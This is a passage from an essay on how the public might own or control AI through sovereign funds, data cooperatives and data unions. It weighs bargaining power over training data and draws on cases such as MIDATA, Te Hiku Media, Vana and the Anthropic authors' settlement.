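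The more lasting answer is to do what Norway did with its oil, and turn a risky source of income into a broad spread of investments. If the AI fund sold four-fifths of its shares and bought a mix of other assets that held their value, a 30% fall in AI shares would cost each citizen $60 instead of $300. The fund's votes in each AI company would also fall from 50% to 10%, the most that Norway's fund may hold.

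The public would have to choose between a steadier dividend and more votes. People who mainly want income should want the fund to sell its shares. People who want control of the companies should want it to keep them and accept a dividend that rises and falls with the industry. They would also have to resist pressure from citizens who had just lost $300 and wanted the commission to help AI share prices recover.

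Keeping the AI shares would still suit people who want the dividend as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. But the insurance would work only if the companies in the fund earned the profits. A foreign rival could earn them instead, or competition among AI companies could keep prices low, so that the gains would go to customers.

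## Owning the data or the model through a cooperative

Some writers propose that people own the data that goes into AI models, or the models themselves, through a cooperative. A public fund earns less when a company it holds no stake in wins the market, but nearly every AI developer needs data that people produce. A cooperative that controlled data every developer needed could set conditions for all of them without a seat on any board.

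### The case for owning data together

People who tag a friend in a photo or review a barber's shop online produce data that technology companies use to train their algorithms, and they usually get only free services in return. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) proposed treating this data at least partly as the users' labour, instead of as something companies find for free. They expected this to spread the gains more evenly and give people a reason to supply better data. Their summary of the paper, published under the same title by the Brookings Institution, a US research centre, adds that paid data work could give people an income and a sense of purpose if AI displaced many jobs.

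They blame market power for the lack of pay. A few large companies buy most of the data, and a large buyer has a reason to hold the price down. Suppose a company pays 1 million people $1 each to correct a chatbot's answers, and would have to offer $1.20 to attract another 100,000. If it pays everyone the same, its bill rises from $1 million to $1.32 million, so each extra person costs it $3.20. It won't hire them if each person's corrections are worth $3, even though they would do the work for $1.20.

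More competition between buyers would help, but the co-authors doubt it would be enough. They also want "data labor unions" that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data, along with laws that give users ownership of their data and perhaps a minimum wage for supplying it.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) extends the argument to today's AI models. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists, researchers and artists used to have some protection because extracting the value from their work took time and effort. AI removes much of that effort, and the value goes to whoever has the most capital.

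Vincent and colleagues propose that large groups of information producers bargain through organisations they trust, over both pay and what developers may do with a model. They think regulation alone will fall short, because AI companies have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate across borders. Competition law is an obstacle because most authors are independent sellers, and the law generally forbids such sellers to agree on a price. Vincent and colleagues want governments to state clearly which joint ventures they would allow.

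A data cooperative lets its members decide together how their data is used. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups should make these decisions because one person's data often describes other people too. For example, a woman who uploads her DNA to a genealogy site reveals something about her brothers, who did not agree to it. But a cooperative can't bind anyone who hasn't joined, so the brothers would still have to persuade their sister if she weren't a member.

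*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, by Garrido-Merchán (2026), presents such cooperatives as an alternative to both private ownership and government control. It builds on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local communities had managed well for centuries. The lasting ones tended to have clear membership, rules that members could change, people who checked for breaches, and penalties that grew with the offence. Breaches are much harder to detect with data than in a fishery, because a developer can copy a dataset unnoticed.

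Trebor Scholz, a scholar at The New School, made a related argument about software in 2014 and called it platform cooperativism. He thinks people who depend on an app like Uber should own a similar one and run it democratically. The consortium he founded held its 2025 conference in Istanbul on cooperative AI. If his idea were applied to AI, users would own the model, which could give them a say over its design and release as well as its training data.

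### What one person's data is worth

One person's bargaining power depends on how much the developer would lose if she alone withdrew her data. This marginal value is usually far below the average value, which is the value of the whole model divided by the number of people who supplied data.

Suppose 10 million people each supply the same amount of data to a model that earns $1 billion a year and makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks. If its error rate is proportional to *N*^(−0.1), where *N* is the number of contributors, doubling the data cuts mistakes by only about 7%. OpenAI researchers found a similar exponent for language models in 2020, although they measured text prediction error rather than task failures. Suppose also that each percentage point added to the error rate costs the developer $30 million a year.

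| Who leaves | Error rate | Yearly loss to the developer | Loss per person who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10.0000001% | $3 | $3 |
| 3 million people (30%) | 10.36% | $10.9 million | $3.63 |
| 9 million people (90%) | 12.59% | $77.7 million | $8.63 |
| Everyone | No model | $1 billion | $100 |

A developer would ignore one person's threat to withdraw $3 of data, and sending the payment might cost more than the data is worth. If 30% of people left together, the developer would notice the $10.9 million loss, but that is only about 1% of its revenue. The loss per person hardly rises, because the other 7 million people supply much the same information. A union could claim close to $100 per person only if virtually everyone joined.

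A strike would also reward the people who broke it. After 3 million people had left, the data of each person who stayed would be worth about $4.44 to the developer instead of $3. Each contributor would therefore want the others to strike while she kept selling, much as small shareholders prefer to leave oversight to someone else.

The developer loses much more per person if the people who leave have something nobody else can supply. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million contributors are the only source of data on a rare disease, and the developer earns $50 million a year from the model's knowledge of that disease. If all 10,000 left together, the developer would lose $5,000 a year for each of them.

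Ordinary posts sell for much less. In 2024 the press reported that Google would pay Reddit, a network of online discussion forums, about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit kept the money, which came to about 82 cents a year for each of its 73 million daily users.

#### Why the threat to leave is weak

The example assumes that people can take their data back, but a developer that has trained on the data can keep using the model. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) proposes a cooperative data trust whose members can leave at any time with all their data, while the trust keeps no copy. That would give the trust's managers a strong reason to behave well, but it would do little about a developer that had already trained on the data.

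*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) points out that any number of companies can use the same data at once, so a market for it needs some way to exclude those who haven't paid. The comparison between data and labour is weakest here, because a data contributor who quits, unlike a worker, leaves copies behind.

Developers can also use substitutes. If the developer in the example could replace the 3 million people's data for $2 million, the strike would cost it $2 million, or 67 cents per striker, instead of $10.9 million. It might buy posts from another website or use synthetic data, which is text or images that an AI model generates. A rival might also train on the outputs of a model that had learned from the cooperative's data, without signing the cooperative's licence.

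Synthetic data can't fully replace human data. Researchers showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose rare knowledge, though mixing in enough human data largely prevents this. A model also can't generate reliable data on events after its training or on a dialect it has hardly encountered. Contributors with fresh or unusual data therefore have more bargaining power than people whose old posts are already in training sets.

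Something like a partial strike has already happened. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, found that between 2023 and 2024 website owners closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Developers kept releasing better models, but some also signed paid licences with large news publishers, which had fresh articles and lawyers that most bloggers lacked.

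### Who decides in real data cooperatives

MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2015, stores health data in encrypted accounts. Account holders decide study by study whether researchers may use their records. People who live in Switzerland can also join the cooperative, and members vote at a general assembly on its articles, board and auditors, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*. Swiss law gives each member one vote.

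Members also elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests. The board could keep researchers out of every account by refusing a request, while a single patient's refusal would barely affect a study. In a February 2026 New York Times article quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*, the economist Zoë Hitzig described this arrangement and offered it as a model for governing the data AI companies hold on their users. She suggested that a cooperative or trust could control that data, with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

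A prize-winning Swiss app for suicide prevention runs on MIDATA's platform. MIDATA does not pay people for their data and puts any surplus back into its services, on the view that such cooperatives, like blood donation, work best without financial incentives. Purtova and van Maanen (2022) argue in *Thinking of data as an economic good* that treating data as something to sell can lead only to the production of more data, and won't achieve policymakers' other goals. MIDATA's approach avoids this problem. A cooperative that paid per record would have a reason to approve doubtful buyers. But MIDATA's members control only the copies in their accounts, and hospitals and insurers hold records of their own.

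Members have less control when their cooperatives pool data on their behalf. Nicole and colleagues describe the Credit Union Data Exchange, which US credit unions helped set up in 2023 to combine anonymised data about their customers. Approved retailers, investors and financial technology firms can pay for access, and the credit unions share the income. Credit union executives hold every seat on the exchange's board. A member who objected to a sale would have to work through her own credit union, which may not have held a contested election in years.

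#### A cooperative that owns its models

READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, runs Transkribus, an AI system that reads old handwriting. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* reports more than 250 members in over 35 countries, mostly archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers. Members buy shares and receive benefits such as free credits, but no profits. Directors run the business, but the general meeting, where members vote, has the final say. Users can train models on documents they have transcribed and choose whether to publish them.

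Most users are not owners. When Transkribus passed 40,000 users, READ-COOP had just over 60 members. The rest could use the models without buying a share, and presumably saw little reason to do so. Even so, READ-COOP has lasted since 2019 and built models that archives want.

READ-COOP's main difficulty now is that other companies' general-purpose models are getting better at reading manuscripts. It made this competition the opening subject of its user conference (*State of Transkribus*, 2026). An archive might prefer to own part of the system it uses, but it could leave if a cheaper model read its letters just as well.

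A cooperative could hardly build its own general-purpose model. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, put the cost of training the largest models at more than $1 billion and think no community-based process can realistically meet it. They expect communities to have more influence over specialised systems built on top of those models. A cooperative with REI's 25 million members could raise $1 billion by charging each of them $40, but it would need more money to run the model and keep it up to date.

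Platform cooperatives have met the same obstacle with much cheaper software. The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing service owned by drivers in New York, had raised only about $300,000 by June 2021, mostly as debt, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) traces how the cooperative's attempts to grow eventually separated its members from the platform they had relied on. Owning the cooperative did not guarantee drivers control of its app. Users who owned an AI cooperative could similarly lose their model if an investor or a cloud supplier controlled the computers it ran on.

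#### Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, or *iwi*. In 2018 it asked people to read out phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language, to help it build a speech recognition system. About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. They probably did so because they trusted Te Hiku, which had been recording their elders for decades.

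Te Hiku, not the individual speakers, decides who may use the recordings. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship, and allows uses that Te Hiku believes will benefit Māori. Te Hiku refused to help a US company that was offering people hourly pay for Māori speech. Te Hiku's own model later transcribed te reo with about 92% accuracy.

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet. OpenAI's paper on the model listed 1,381 hours of te reo in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku's licence covered its own recordings but not Māori speech that other people had put online. Te Hiku still has carefully transcribed recordings and a model it controls, which may help Māori speakers more than a veto over OpenAI would.

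#### Voting with tokens

Vana, a San Francisco start-up, uses a different kind of organisation, in which people who contribute to a data pool receive digital tokens that carry votes. The best-known pool is r/datadao, which collects data from Reddit users. The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data* reported that users would vote on what to do with the data, including whether to rent it to AI companies.

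The pool's token holders approved a licence for Flower AI, which makes software for training models across many computers, by 4.51 million tokens to about 29,000. The proposal assigned the revenue to running costs, recruiting contributors and marketing, and left payments to contributors for a separate vote. A vote on new voting rules in April 2025 drew about 4.8 million tokens, and 98.9% were in favour.

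The tallies count tokens rather than people, so turnout among the people who supplied the data could have been far lower than they suggest. Suppose 1,000 contributors hold 500 tokens each and one investor holds 600,000. The investor can outvote all of them. Tokens can also be transferred, so some voters may never have used Reddit. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, which studies this kind of voting in general, warns that large holders may buy enough votes to profit at small holders' expense.

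The April 2025 proposal, r/datadao's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration*, tried to limit this by requiring more tokens for each additional vote. Ten votes would take 100 tokens and 100 votes would take 10,000, so a holder with 100 times as many tokens would get only ten times as many votes. But someone who divided 10,000 tokens equally among 100 accounts could cast 1,000 votes. The proposal relied on non-transferable voting tokens and a blacklist to prevent this, but these safeguards might be hard to enforce if holders could split their ordinary tokens first.

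In a cooperative with one vote per member, the investor with 600,000 tokens would have no more votes than any contributor. Vana's design has the advantage of paying early contributors in tokens they can sell, but those who sell them also give up their say over the data.

#### Why Driver's Seat closed

Driver's Seat was a US cooperative for drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Its free app recorded their hours, mileage and pay and helped them see which company paid best. The cooperative planned to support itself by selling combined data to city governments. Drivers who used the app could become members, who could share in any profits and serve on the elected board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation.

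By 2024 the cooperative had stopped operating on its own. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024) describes it as part of the Worker's Algorithm Observatory, a project that studies gig platforms. The Platform Co-op Directory lists only ten members for the cooperative and gives its difficulties as finding funding and competing for market share.

Its business model had several weaknesses. A city might need traffic data only occasionally, and Uber and Lyft had far more of it. Drivers could also track their earnings with commercial apps such as Gridwise. They wanted the cooperative's app mainly to help them earn more on their next shift, not to vote on data sales. The research project kept the part that was useful for investigating the platforms, and that part did not need to make a profit.

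### What authors received from Anthropic

The best-known payment for AI training data gave its recipients money but no control. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a federal court in California gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covered 482,460 works, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and costs. By default, the author and publisher of a trade book split the payment equally, so the author's share was about $1,550 before those deductions.

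The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain any model. It gave authors no vote, no right to know how Anthropic used their work and no power to forbid a use of Claude. But it ended only claims over past conduct, did not license future training, and left authors free to sue over Claude's output.

The authors were in a strong position because Anthropic had used pirated copies. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the top rate, damages for all the works would have exceeded $72 billion. Three authors sued on behalf of everyone affected, and the others were included unless they opted out, so free riding could not break up the group.

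The authors had lost on training itself. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. Under that ruling, a developer can train on a book for the price of one copy. That price is close to what the marginal value example would predict for one book among millions. Another California judge wrote in the same week that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal, so authors may yet gain the power to refuse.

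### When data gives its owners a veto

The authors were a large, organised group with an enforceable claim, but almost any one of their books was replaceable. Te Hiku had scarce recordings and its community's backing, but could not stop OpenAI from finding other Māori speech. Data owners can veto a model only if the developer cannot get similar data elsewhere and the owners can both refuse as a group and stop anyone who ignores the refusal.

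Hollywood's screenwriters came closer than most data owners to collective control over AI. About 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days in 2023. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that their agreement barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of its members. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the writers' agreement did not settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts.

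The writers could withhold scripts they had not yet written, which nobody could copy. A data union would have the same advantage if it represented people who produce new data that developers keep needing, such as doctors who check a medical model's answers. It would then be much like an ordinary union and would not need to own any data.

Licences are easier to enforce when users of the licensed material have to operate in public. CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives, publishes its software but lets only worker-owned businesses use it commercially. Democracy at Work's *they just kept riding* counts more than 70 cooperatives in at least 12 countries in the federation. If a large delivery company used the software, somebody would probably notice. A developer that trained on a dataset against the terms of its licence would be much harder to catch, because developers normally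 keep their training data secret.

A cooperative can avoid part of this problem by never handing over the data. *What are DataDAOs?* describes Vana's design, in which a developer's approved program runs on the records inside a secure system. This can stop a buyer from copying the records, but once a trained model leaves the system, the owners depend on the licence again. *Terms of Care* (2026) examines how disability communities could turn their shared expectations about data into licence terms. A term that banned use in police surveillance, for example, would have little effect unless the community could inspect how the developer used the model and afford to sue.

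In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed the strongest penalty so far for misusing people's data to develop AI. It made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with photos from users it had misled. The agency acted for the users, so they did not need a cooperative. A cooperative could do more if the law let it demand the same remedy when a developer breached its licence. Developers would then risk losing a whole model by misusing the cooperative's data, so even a small group with ordinary data would matter to them.

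Even a perfect veto over data would cover only some of the important decisions. Māori speakers could keep their voices out of a surveillance system, but they could not make a company delay a dangerous model trained on other data. Users who owned a model outright could delay its release, but they would probably own only a specialised model that did not pose the gravest dangers.

Dangerous data might be an exception. Suppose a handful of laboratories held the only good measurements of which mutations make a virus spread faster. If they agreed to keep those measurements out of AI training, they could make it harder for any model to help someone build a biological weapon. But a few expert laboratories are not a broad group of owners, and the governments that fund them could impose the same rule.
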